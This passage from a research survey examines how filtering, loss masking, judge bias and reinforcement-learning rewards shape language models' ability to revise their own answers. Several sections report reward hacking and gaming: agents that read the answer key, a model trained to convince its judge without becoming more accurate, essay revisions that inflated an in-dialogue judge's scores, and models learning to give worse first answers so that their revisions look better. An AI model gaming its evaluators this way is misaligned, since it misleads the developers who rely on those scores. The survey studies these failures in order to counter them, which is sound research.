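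More rounds of revision don't make up for this. When Kumar and colleagues asked for ten attempts at each MATH problem, the model trained on assembled pairs did not improve after the second attempt. They conclude that training on new dialogues from the current model can fix the distribution shift but not the tendency to barely edit, so they turned to reinforcement learning.

### A study that favours the stricter filter

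Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared their improving filter with the non-decreasing one, which also keeps right answers that stay right. The non-decreasing filter did not beat the improving filter in any of eight comparisons on factual questions, although Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that it should. The table gives the accuracy of the revisions in the best of ten rounds. The two middle columns show whether the original or the latest model wrote the first answers, and which of the two was fine-tuned.

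| Model | First answers from | Fine-tuning starts from | Improving filter | Non-decreasing filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | original | original | 20.8 ± 1.4 | 19.8 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | original | latest | 21.2 ± 1.6 | 20.6 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | latest | original | 23.2 ± 2.3 | 22.2 ± 2.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | latest | latest | 23.0 ± 2.4 | 22.8 ± 2.2 |
| Phi3-mini | original | original | 35.4 ± 1.0 | 34.8 ± 1.3 |
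| Phi3-mini | original | latest | 37.4 ± 0.9 | 37.4 ± 1.0 |
| Phi3-mini | latest | original | 38.4 ± 1.2 | 35.6 ± 6.6 |
| Phi3-mini | latest | latest | 39.4 ± 1.2 | 35.6 ± 7.4 |

Six of the eight differences are one point or less, which is at most five of the 500 test questions. The two larger ones have very wide ranges for the non-decreasing filter. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the ranges don't measure how much the results would vary across repeated training. They also picked the best round by its test score, which inflates the results for every setting, especially those that fluctuate most.

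Another sign of noise is that the same Qwen setting has different results in the filter comparison and in an earlier test of sample sizes. Its revisions score 23.2% in one and 24.8% in the other, and this 1.6-point gap is larger than any difference between the filters for that model.

The other evidence for strict filtering comes from Phi3-mini. When each round of fine-tuning started from the latest model, rounds that kept more dialogues tended to bring smaller gains in revision accuracy (r = −0.51). This correlation accounts for about a quarter of the variation, and no other setting showed a significant one. The extra dialogues may not have caused the smaller gains, because the number of dialogues kept and the size of the gains could both change as training goes on.

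Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that the non-decreasing filter hurt Phi3-mini because it retained fewer corrections, which made training unstable. But from the same set of dialogues, this filter keeps everything that the improving filter keeps, plus the unchanged right answers. Their explanation would make sense if they meant a smaller share of real corrections, since the extra dialogues do reduce that share. It also fits poorly with their own finding that more data went with smaller gains. A shortage of corrections did stop one Qwen run, but that run used the improving filter, which kept nothing.

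### Why the results differ

One possible reason is that the models in the two studies started at different levels. Revising can only spoil answers that are right to begin with, so a weak model has less to lose. Yang and colleagues write the accuracy after revision as

a₂ = a₁·k + (1 − a₁)·c

where a₁ is the accuracy of the first answers, k the share of right answers kept and c the share of wrong answers repaired. Revising raises accuracy when

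a₁ < c / (c + 1 − k)

After training on real wrong-to-right dialogues, Kumar and colleagues' model kept 65% of its right answers and repaired 12% of its wrong ones. At those rates, revising lowers accuracy if more than about 25% of first answers are right, and 55% of the model's were. Before training, Qwen answered 21.2% of the factual questions correctly and Phi3-mini 29.4%. If they kept and repaired answers at the same rates as Kumar and colleagues' model, revising would raise Qwen's accuracy to 23.2% and lower Phi3-mini's to 27.5%. Instead, when the original model wrote the first answers and the improving filter selected the data, Qwen's revisions were no better than its first answers, and Phi3-mini's were better by 6 to 8 points. A low starting accuracy therefore doesn't explain the conflict by itself.

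The source of the first answers explains more of Phi3-mini's gain of 6 to 8 points, which came from revising answers by the original model. When the latest model wrote the first answers, the best revisions scored only 3.2 points higher than the best first answers in one setting and 0.2 in the other. Much of the improvement from training appeared in the first answers, whose score rose from 29.4% to as high as 39.2%, even though loss masking limited training to the revisions. This agrees with Kumar and colleagues' finding that a model can get better at correcting a fixed set of answers without getting better at correcting its own.

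The prompts asking for a revision also differed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues included two worked examples, one of which shows a right answer left unchanged, so even a model trained with the improving filter saw an example of keeping an answer. Kumar and colleagues gave no such examples and suggested to the model that there might be an error. Yang and colleagues showed that the wording of the prompt can have a large effect even without training. On BoolQ, Llama-3-8B kept 86.0% of its right answers when they repeated the question, 96.1% when the prompt encouraged confidence, and 54.6% when it encouraged criticism. Under the same three prompts, it corrected 29.8%, 8.9% and 62.3% of its wrong answers.

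Models also differ in how often they change their answers before this training. When Yang and colleagues asked the BoolQ questions a second time, DeepSeek-7B-Chat kept 98.8% of its right answers and corrected 1.2% of its wrong ones, while GPT-3.5 Turbo kept 75.7% and corrected 58.8%. More examples of changed answers are probably safer for a model like DeepSeek-7B-Chat than for one that already changes its answers often.

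The effect of revision can depend on the task, even for a single model. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed no right answers to wrong ones on logical formulas, but Stav and colleagues found that in the word game Codenames it changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. Across the parts of a difficult reasoning benchmark, revising helped more where answers were easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65). These results come from prompting alone, but they suggest that the same filtered data could be harmless on one task and damaging on another.

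### What loss masking changes

Loss masking lets a model see a wrong first answer without training to imitate it. Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, write the loss as

L = −Σₜ mₜ · log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 0 for each token of a wrong first answer and 1 for each token of the critique and the revision.

Suppose the first answer is "7 × 8 = 54", the revision is "7 × 8 = 56", and before training the model gives 54 a probability of 5% in the first answer. Without masking, that token adds −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0 to the loss, and training reduces the loss by making 54 more likely. Masking the first answer removes this term, but the model still learns to write 56 in a revision that follows the mistaken 54.

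Without masking, a stricter threshold also makes the model practise worse answers, because it selects dialogues with lower first scores.

Han, Liang and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *Small Language Model Can Self-Correct*. They trained five models with 6 to 13 billion parameters on about 15,000 examples in which a model answers, judges its answer and revises it if necessary. The correct answers used as revisions came from the datasets, and GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations. They trained two versions of each model on the same data, one with the wrong first answers masked and one without masking. These are the results for CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options.

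| Model | Masked: first → final accuracy | Unmasked: first → final accuracy | Masked: answers judged right | Unmasked: answers judged right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuteGPT-7B | 23.2 → 26.9 | 18.8 → 31.2 | 87.7% | 2.2% |
| CuteGPT-13B | 36.6 → 37.9 | 20.5 → 34.2 | 42.2% | 1.9% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 34.3 → 38.7 | 26.0 → 32.9 | 52.7% | 50.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 25.9 → 26.2 | 13.8 → 13.9 | 98.9% | 39.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 32.4 → 32.6 | 31.5 → 32.4 | 97.5% | 97.5% |

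Without masking, all five models gave worse first answers on the first set of questions, and four of the five did on the second. The average loss across both sets was 6.3 points. Vicuna-7B fell to 13.8%, well below the 20% expected from guessing. It may have learned to give wrong answers, although answers in an unreadable format could also lower the score.

The unmasked CuteGPT-13B improved by 13.7 points between its first and final answers, compared with 1.3 points for the masked version, but its final accuracy was lower. It had more room to improve because it had learned to give poor first answers. A developer who compared the two versions by improvement alone would pick the worse one. CuteGPT-7B is an exception, because its final answers on CommonsenseQA were better without masking.

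Without masking, both CuteGPT models judged about 98% of their answers to be wrong. Han, Liang and colleagues attribute this to training data with more wrong first answers than right ones, and say that masking prevents the imbalance from mattering. But the judgments count towards the loss with or without masking, so they stay imbalanced. Masking may work indirectly, by stopping the model from associating its own first answers with error.

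Evidence from single answers and software agents also favours masking. In *ROSS* (2026), the AllSpark Team retrained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on successful answers from earlier in its training, after a second model had marked the parts worth imitating. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 58.40% to 62.20% when only those parts counted towards the loss, and to 58.49% when all the text counted. In a separate mathematics run, the gap between masking and not masking was only about 0.7 points. The mask also removed repetition and detours, so the benefit didn't come only from hiding mistakes. *SWE-Lego* (2026) reports a gain of more than 2 points from masking the faulty steps of agents that fix software. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025) also masks faulty steps because an agent might otherwise learn them.

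Masking may not always be necessary. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained models on synthetic school mathematics problems with inserted mistakes and retries. At three mistake rates, the models' solutions contained mostly similar amounts of unnecessary work with and without masking.

Masking the first answers also doesn't make up for the lack of right ones in the training data. Yang and colleagues trained only on the final answer, with the first answer as context, and their model still learned to reject nearly every right answer on BoolQ. Masking is also unlikely to explain the conflict between the two filtering studies. Moskvoretskii and colleagues masked the first answers, and Kumar and colleagues found no sign that their model had learned to give worse first answers. Its first-answer accuracy rose from 52.6% to 55.4% after training on real corrections.

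### More attempts at the same success rate

A model can learn to revise more often without getting any better at it. The rate of successful corrections is the rate of attempts multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed, and training can change one without the other. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, measured these two rates separately. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write responses that begin off topic, admit the mistake and then answer properly. They masked the off-topic part and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures of these examples and ordinary responses, with corrections making up between 10% and 90% of each mixture.

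The researchers pushed the model off topic by altering its internal activations as it wrote, adjusting the strength so that first attempts were about equally poor for every training mixture. With more corrections in the training data, the model stopped and started again more often, but the share of new attempts that improved on the first stayed about the same. The experiment used one small model and corrections written by a different model, and the push continued during the second attempt, which may have limited how good any correction could be.

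Kumar and colleagues' results show a similar pattern in mathematics. The original model corrected about 10% of its wrong answers, and the models trained only on wrong-to-right data corrected 11% or 12%. Training on assembled pairs mostly affected how often the model changed right answers to wrong ones.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. It studies a blind spot in which models fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's. Fine-tuning on examples of error correction reduced this blind spot by 76%. But the benchmark inserts an error into every answer, so a model that simply tried to correct itself more often would score higher, and the test could not measure whether that model also changed right answers to wrong ones.

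Han, Di and colleagues combined several of the remedies. In their training data, some responses gave a right first answer and ended after a critique confirmed it, while others gave a wrong first answer and then revised it. They masked the wrong first answers. Fine-tuning on this data still lowered average accuracy over eight benchmarks from 43.6% to 39.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 34.1% to 26.5% for a 3-billion-parameter one, though it raised a Llama model's from 24.7% to 29.2%. The smaller Qwen model's largest loss was on a science test, where it fell from 69.2% to 29.7% after training only on math problems. But both Qwen models also did worse on the math benchmark MATH500, so unfamiliar subjects explain only part of the decline.

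## When does a higher score reflect the wrong kind of improvement?

A higher score reflects the wrong kind of improvement when the scorer rewards changes that don't make the answer better, such as added length, a confident tone or neater formatting. Scoring the answers again tends to reduce random errors, but it doesn't remove a judge's bias towards long answers. Raising the improvement threshold can then make the training data worse by removing small repairs and keeping cosmetic changes that raise the score a lot.

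Write b(y) for the judge's bias on an answer y, meaning the gap between its average score over many scorings and the answer's true quality. With D for the true improvement, the average measured improvement is

Δ = D + b(y₂) − b(y₁)

The last two terms cancel only if the judge is equally biased on both answers. A judge that scores every answer two points too high would let weaker answers past an absolute threshold, but it leaves Δ unchanged. Biases distort an improvement filter when they depend on something the revision changes.

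### Repairs and polish

Suppose 100 dialogues pass a threshold of τ = 1. In 60 of them, the revision fixes a real error and gains 1 point. In the other 40, the revision leaves the error in place, adds length and polish, and gains 3 points. Raising the threshold to τ = 2 removes all 60 repairs from the training data and keeps the 40 polished revisions, even though the average gain rises from 1.8 points to 3.

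Raising the threshold τ favors the unwanted feature only if that feature can produce larger gains than the wanted one. If repairs gained 3 points and polish gained 1, raising τ to 2 would keep the repairs and remove the polish. How often each produces large gains matters more than its average gain. Suppose repairs and polish are equally common and both gain 1 point on average, with normally distributed gains, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for repairs and 1 for polish. A threshold of 1 keeps half of each. A threshold of 2 keeps 2.3% of the repairs and 15.9% of the polish, so polish makes up 87% of what is left.

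Score gains from polish can easily span a wider range than gains from fixing mistakes. An answer with one small mistake has only one thing to fix, but a model can always make it longer. Gains from fixing mistakes are likely to span the wider range when the judge puts most weight on correctness and the first answer is badly wrong.

### Length and wording

Judges differ in how they treat length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three preferred the longer answer, with preference scores of 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and a Claude model leaned towards the shorter answer at −0.12. When the shorter answer was instead cut off before the end, the five judges chose the complete one 88% to 100% of the time.

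A judge's bias toward longer answers matters most when two answers are otherwise similar. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that every model it tested as a judge of spoken answers preferred the longer of two equally rated ones. This barely affected its rankings of whole systems, because only about a fifth of the examples were ties. But a first answer and its revision are often close in quality, so in a self-correction dataset the same bias could determine which one scores higher in many more cases.

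A developer can measure the bias by padding some answers without adding content, and then subtract it:

adjusted Δ = Δ − β·(words added)

If padding earns 1 point per 100 words, β is 0.01. A polished revision's 3-point gain with 300 extra words then falls to 0, while a repair's 1-point gain with 20 extra words falls only to 0.8. The correction is crude because it also penalizes necessary words. If a repair needs 150 extra words to supply a missing step, its gain would fall from 1 to −0.5. For a judge that prefers short answers, β should be negative, so using another judge's β could increase the error.

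Instructions to the judge can also help. *Refine-n-Judge* included conciseness among its judging criteria and penalised long answers. When its pipeline started from deliberately wordy answers, the final versions were 52% shorter. General remedies for judge bias have been less successful. *Judging the Judges* tried 20 combinations of judge and strategy on MT-Bench, and only two improvements remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

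Length controls don't catch wording that raises a judge's score without improving the answer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser exploited a judge's heavy weighting of certain keywords by rewriting the prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of them. This raised the score without adding meaning. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes judges that give high scores to answers that merely claim to be correct. It addressed this by telling the judge to ignore such claims and to quote supporting text for each requirement it marked as met. Regrading this way lowered the mean score from 0.83. Self-correction dialogues are prone to the same problem, since a model asked to revise can easily write that it has now checked everything.

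### Judges that see the dialogue

In an early demonstration of the problem, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) had a language model revise 23 human-written college application essays five times each. A second copy of the same model scored each version from 1 to 10 and gave feedback for the next revision. The reviser and the judge each saw either one or three earlier rounds, which made four settings and 92 series of essays for each model.

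Pan and colleagues also hired 23 human raters with humanities backgrounds. Three of them graded each essay using the same criteria as the judge, and no rater saw two versions from the same series. For comparison, another copy of the model graded single essays without seeing the dialogue.

With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the dialogue scored the original essays about the same as the human raters did, but scored the revisions much higher than they did. Its scores levelled off near the end, while the human scores fell in the last round. A copy of the same model that saw only single essays gave scores close to the human ones, so a general preference for polished prose can't explain the gap.

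The gap was clear when the judge and the author saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider when both saw three rounds instead of one. It was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers of rounds. Of the four qualities that the raters graded separately, only grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both the humans and the judge. Human scores for depth, detail and style stopped rising after one revision or fell later. An improvement filter using the inside judge's scores would have counted many of these revisions as large gains and kept them.

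GPT-4 diverged less. Its judge still scored the middle versions higher than people did, but human scores rose towards the end.

A simple remedy is to score each answer in a separate request, without the dialogue. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence for this in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, although the bias they found ran in the opposite direction. They had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a supposed earlier score, which was a random number below 4. Seven of the eight models scored the same texts lower on average in this condition. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B.

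In a self-correction filter, this effect would pull the revision's score towards a low first score, which would shrink Δ and make the filter reject real repairs. Telling the judge to ignore the earlier score didn't reliably help. In a test with GPT-4.1 on one summary, the score dropped by 0.43 points without the warning and 0.46 with it. But in a separate experiment on sorting messages into categories, the warning removed the average loss of accuracy. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving out irrelevant information about earlier scores where possible.

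### What later models do

Later models can still give polished answers higher scores, even when they judge each answer separately. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 each rewrote 60 conference papers once, and three AI reviewers scored the papers before and after. The rewriting raised scores, and a disproportionate share of the changes were stylistic, such as adding "robust" and "consistent" or hedging with "may" and "suggests".

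In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) ran a longer test with 984 papers. For ten rounds, a Qwen3.6 model reviewed each paper and edited it in response. In the strictest setting, the model could make only superficial edits, and another copy of it checked each one. They also had the reviewer score the unedited papers repeatedly to measure how often the score rises by chance.

| Edits allowed | Score rose | Unchanged | Score fell |
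|---|---|---|---|
| None (rescored only) | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Superficial only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Anything, including fabricated results | 36% | 36% | 28% |

A filter that accepted any rise in score would keep 36% of the superficially edited papers, but also 27% of papers in which nothing had changed. Much of what passed would therefore reflect random variation in the scores, with a smaller systematic effect from the edits. Some of the edits may have made the papers clearer and deserved a higher score, but no human raters checked this.

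These results also show the limits of requiring a revision to stay close to the first answer, as Welleck and colleagues' closeness term does. This requirement discourages padding, which changes the text a lot. But it does little to discourage superficial edits, which are small by design and raised scores more reliably than unrestricted edits did.

### Wrong answers that convince the judge

When developers don't have the right answers to a task, they may ask a judge whether each answer looks correct. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own verdicts. The model wrote four answers to each GSM8K problem, judged them without a reference answer, and was trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy had gone from 21% to 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy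 low by preventing the model from reasoning at length.

The size of the possible error follows from simple arithmetic. If A is the true accuracy, t the share of right answers the judge accepts and f the share of wrong answers it accepts, then

pass rate − A = (1 − A)·f − A·(1 − t) ≤ 1 − A

Scores can't be inflated much when a model is already right nearly all the time. In one test where the model reasoned at length and began with 84% accuracy, the gap was only 9 points.

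An improvement filter selects revisions of wrong answers, so a low repair rate leaves it with little protection from the judge's mistakes. Kumar and colleagues' model repaired only 10% to 12% of its wrong answers. Suppose a judge correctly rejects 100 wrong first answers, and the model repairs 10 of them. If the judge accepts all 10 correct revisions and 72% of the wrong ones, the training data will contain about 65 failed corrections, and only 13% of it will be sound. Zhou measured the 72% rate on answers from a model trained to convince the judge, so the judge might accept fewer wrong revisions from an ordinary model.

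The 72% came from a judge that Zhou told to recompute the solution before deciding. When the same judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the given one, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. At that rate, one failed correction in the example above would pass instead of 65, and about 90% of the kept data would be sound.

This remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer short enough to compare. Zhou also tested it on programming, selecting the solution the judge rated highest out of 16, which resembles picking the best of several revisions. When an 8-billion-parameter judge wrote its own solution first, the gap between its pass rate and the true pass rate fell from 38 to 23 points. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the gap rose from 59 to 64 points because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong.

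### A second judge

A developer can also check the selected dialogues with a judge that took no part in selecting them. *Refine-n-Judge* applied a similar check to its trained models. It used Llama-3.3-70B to revise answers and select the better ones, then fine-tuned that model and a smaller Llama model on the results. It used four judges to compare the fine-tuned models with the same models trained on the unrevised data. For the smaller model, the Llama judge preferred the version trained on revisions in 69% of comparisons, while GPT-4, Gemini and Claude preferred it in 62% to 64%. For the larger model, the Llama judge preferred that version in 72% of comparisons and the other three in 69% to 71%.

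The selecting judge was the most favourable in both cases, which fits other research on self-preference. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) reviews evidence that judges favour text like their own, and more strongly the better they recognise it. Most of the improvement remained when outside judges did the scoring, but those judges could have shared some of the same preferences, and no people took part in the comparison.

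Zhou's results show that different judges can share preferences that lead them to accept the same wrong answers. After training, a Llama judge accepted 57% of the Qwen model's wrong answers and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, both more than before. Even when all three judges had to agree, they accepted 55% in one run and an average of 65% across three runs. The newly accepted wrong answers were shorter than the earlier ones, so controlling for length would not have removed them either.

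Larger judges may be harder to fool. *RLSR* (2025) found that misleading calculations and formatting easily fooled small judges but not GPT-4o. But in Zhou's tests, a Qwen judge with 14 billion parameters still accepted 77% of the wrong answers. A different model is therefore a useful check on preferences specific to the selecting judge, but a judge that works out its own answer gives stronger evidence.

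### Repaired format

Even with an exact answer checker, a score can rise when only the format has changed. The checker first has to find the final answer in the model's text, usually after a marker the model was told to use. If the model leaves out the marker or reaches its length limit before writing it, the checker finds no answer and gives a score of 0. A revision that states the same correct answer in the expected format then scores 1.

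Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how much of the apparent benefit of revision comes from this. They asked models to review their own answers without outside feedback and divided the change in accuracy into three parts:

change in accuracy = content + format repaired − format lost

The table gives some of the 29 main results in percentage points. "Content" is the net gain from problems where the checker could read both answers, calculated as wrong-to-right cases minus right-to-wrong ones. "Format repaired" covers problems where the first answer was unreadable and the revision was right. "Format lost" covers problems where the first answer was right and the revision was unreadable. ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions, and TriviaQA is a set of questions with short factual answers.

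| Model and test | Total change | Content | Format repaired | Format lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MMLU | +10.5 | 0 | +10.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MATH | +10.3 | 0 | +10.2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, ARC | −2.3 | −5.3 | +3.3 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 | 0 |

The 2-billion-parameter model appeared to gain 8 points on MMLU, although its readable answers got worse after revision. TriviaQA was an exception, because most of the gain there came from changed answers. Much larger models showed the same pattern as the mid-sized ones. Tencent's Hy3 gained 27.5 points on MMLU without changing the content of its answers, but the checker couldn't read about half of its first answers.

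Chen and colleagues didn't train on these dialogues, but their results show which ones a filter would select. The 4-billion-parameter model answered 400 MMLU questions, and none of its readable answers changed. A filter that keeps only dialogues scored as going from wrong to right would have kept 42, all with an unreadable first answer. Training on them might teach the model the useful habit of finishing its answers properly, but they contain little evidence of a model finding an error.

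The reasoning in an unreadable first answer could also have been leading to a wrong conclusion that the revision corrected. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the reasoning in both answers fixed and forced the model to add a final answer in a valid form. Format explained most of the apparent gain but perhaps not all of it. The 4-billion-parameter model's gain on MMLU fell from 10.5 points to 4.8. In the six combinations of model and test where at least 8% of first answers were unreadable, the forced answers closed 55% to 85% of the gap between the total change and the content change (median 71%).

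The wording of the prompt can reverse the result. Revision seemed to lower the 2-billion-parameter model's MMLU score by 5.3 points with an early prompt that often led to unfinished answers, but to raise it by 8.0 points with clearer instructions and more space. A developer can avoid much of this effect by forcing a valid final answer in both turns, or by dropping dialogues in which either answer is unreadable.

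Grading errors matter less when they affect the first answer and the revision equally. When Chen and colleagues regraded MATH answers with software that recognises equivalent formulas, 92 of 326 readable cases for the 4-billion-parameter model changed from wrong to right. The content change stayed the same because the original, stricter grader had treated first answers and revisions alike.

### Right answers for bad reasons

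A readable and correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the method is invalid. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, use this example to illustrate one of six kinds of unsound solution they found in a model trained only on final answers. In another kind, which they call miracle steps, the reasoning breaks down and the correct result then appears without justification.

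Such results may come partly from memory. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning first, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other kinds. A request to revise gives a model another chance to jump to a remembered answer. If it does, the dialogue would pass any filter that checks only whether the answer is right, and would train the model on reasoning that corrects nothing.

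Stronger models also reached right answers through unsound reasoning on a deliberately hard set of 32 questions. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them with unsound reasoning, and the smaller o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them with unsound reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found similar jumps in reasoning, along with errors of logic, calculation and concept, and found that general models made more of them than specialised mathematics models on hard competition problems.

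Grading the reasoning as well as the answer can help. Mang and colleagues trained a reward model to score whole solutions against a list of requirements for each problem, then used it in reinforcement learning. Miracle steps fell by 71%. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, the share of problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. A filter could grade revisions the same way, although the grader would be another proxy with its own biases.

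Unit tests can miss errors in the same way. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, and the only tests are [1, 2, 3] and [4, 5]. A first answer that returns the first number fails both tests. A revision that returns the last number passes both, for a gain of 1, but would fail on [3, 1]. Extra tests not used in the filtering would expose the error, especially tests that compare the program's output on random inputs with that of a slow but reliable program. The model must also have no access to the tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes self-improving agents that read the answer key and scored 100% on all six sets of tasks, while runs without cheating scored between 35% and 89%.

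A checker that accepts any text containing the reference answer, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues used for factual questions, is even easier to satisfy. If a model first names Sydney as the capital of Australia and then writes that the capital is Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra, its score rises from 0 to 1. Longer revisions have more chances to include the right answer. Chen and colleagues found a related fault in an early version of their checker, which could accept any standalone letter as a multiple-choice answer. In two sets of ARC results, the letter the checker extracted matched the model's answer to a direct follow-up only 28% to 43% of the time. Requiring one final answer in a marked place removes most of this problem.

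### Human audits

People can check a sample of the accepted dialogues to see whether each revision fixed something. *LLM-REVal* (2025) similarly audited revised research papers whose AI review scores had risen. Two annotators looked at issues that the AI reviewer had raised about the original paper but not about the revision. Changes to the text could have resolved 174 of these issues, and the revisions had addressed 81 of those (47%). The higher scores therefore reflected some real improvement, but the reviewer had also dropped many complaints that still applied.

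If people rate 200 randomly chosen accepted dialogues, they can estimate the share of real corrections to within about 7 percentage points. Running a second judge on all the accepted dialogues can make this estimate more precise, but only if the judge agrees with people often enough. Suppose the judge approves 80% of all accepted dialogues, and on the sample it approves 82% while people approve 60%. Its approval rate is 22 points too high on the sample, so the estimate for the whole dataset is 80 − 22 = 58%.

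In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) used expert labels both to correct estimates in this way and to improve the judge. Their judge, GPT-5-mini, was too strict when grading steps in mathematical solutions. They told it how its ratings differed from the experts' and had it grade new steps. The gap between its approval rate and the experts' fell from 7.8 points to 0.9. The feedback made the judge less strict but no better at telling sound steps from unsound ones, and it didn't help judges that lacked the necessary skill.

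Uniform strictness would mostly cancel in Δ, but GPT-5-mini was stricter with some kinds of step than with others, which matters more for an improvement filter. It scored steps that verify earlier work 11.9 points too low, so it could undervalue a revision because the model had checked its answer. An audit can reveal this pattern only if people label enough examples of each kind of step.

The audit also needs fresh examples. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge's labels matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to adjust it, but only 52% on the full set of 54. People also disagree with each other, which is a reason to have several rate each dialogue, as Pan and colleagues did. Hatzel and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.26 between human reviewers' scores for the same paper. Even so, human ratings can reveal what the score used for selection misses. In Gulcehre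 and colleagues' study, a second batch of training raised the reward model's scores but not the human ratings.

To choose a threshold, the developer can review dialogues across the whole range of Δ, including some that the filter would reject, and compare the share of real corrections at each level. If that share rises with Δ, a stricter threshold selects better data. If it falls, the largest gains come mostly from something other than real corrections, and the developer needs to fix the scorer before raising the threshold.

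## Does rewarding improvement during reinforcement learning work better than filtering?

Rewarding improvement worked better than filtering in the most direct comparison. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH with a reward for improvement, and its revised answers reached 64.4% accuracy. None of the models they fine-tuned on filtered dialogues or assembled pairs exceeded 55.0%. Results on other models are more mixed, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to give a poor first answer so that the revision shows a larger improvement.

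### From a filter to a reward

A filter uses Δ once, to decide whether a dialogue enters the training data. In reinforcement learning, the current model keeps generating new dialogues, and the reward for each one determines how training changes the model. Kumar and colleagues compare each reward with the average reward of other samples. If four answers to a problem earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first is 1 above the average of the other three, and each of the rest is a third below the average of the other three. Training makes the first answer more likely and the rest less likely, so the model also learns from failures, which a filter would discard.

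The first answers also stay up to date, because the current model writes them. This deals with the distribution shift that affects fine-tuning on stored dialogues, but it isn't enough by itself. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only correct revisions, accuracy rose on both attempts but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing most of its answers. They point out that a model can do equally well on the training problems by correcting its mistakes or by answering correctly the first time and repeating the answer. Only the first strategy teaches it to correct mistakes on new problems.

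### SCoRe's two stages

Their method, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), tries to make correction the easier strategy to learn. In the first stage, the model maximises

r₂ − β₂·KL₁

Here r₂ is 1 if the revision is right and 0 if it is wrong. KL₁ measures how far the model's probabilities for the first answer have moved from the original model's, and β₂ sets the penalty for moving. Because this penalty keeps the first answer much as it was, the model can increase its reward only by revising better.

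The second stage trains both answers. The first answer earns r₁, its own correctness, and the revision earns

r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

The second term is the improvement bonus. Kumar and colleagues set α to 10, which gives these rewards:

| First answer → revision | Reward for first answer | Reward for revision | Improvement filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong → right | 0 | 11 | keep |
| right → right | 1 | 1 | drop |
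| wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | drop |
| right → wrong | 1 | −10 | drop |

The filter treats the last three cases alike, but the reward is 11 higher for keeping a right answer than for changing it to a wrong one. It is also 11 higher for correcting a wrong answer than for failing to correct it.

The margins are equal because r₁ can no longer change by the time the model revises, so subtracting it doesn't affect which revision earns the most. Averaged over many samples, the bonus has the same effect as multiplying the revision's reward by 11. In practice, it makes revisions count for much more than first answers during training, although Kumar and colleagues describe it as a reward for progress.

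### Results and ablations

The model trained with SCoRe answered 60.0% of the 500 MATH test problems correctly on its first attempt and 64.4% after revision. When revising, it corrected 29 wrong answers and changed 7 right answers to wrong ones, whereas the original model corrected 23 and changed 79 to wrong ones. Most of the improvement in revision therefore came from keeping right answers. First-attempt accuracy was also 7.4 points higher than the original model's, a larger gain than the 4.4 points from revising.

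On HumanEval, a Gemini 1.0 Pro model trained with SCoRe scored 52.4% on its first answers and 64.6% after revising them, while the original model went from 53.7% to 56.7%. Here, training didn't improve the first answers, and the benefit came from revision.

Kumar and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on MATH:

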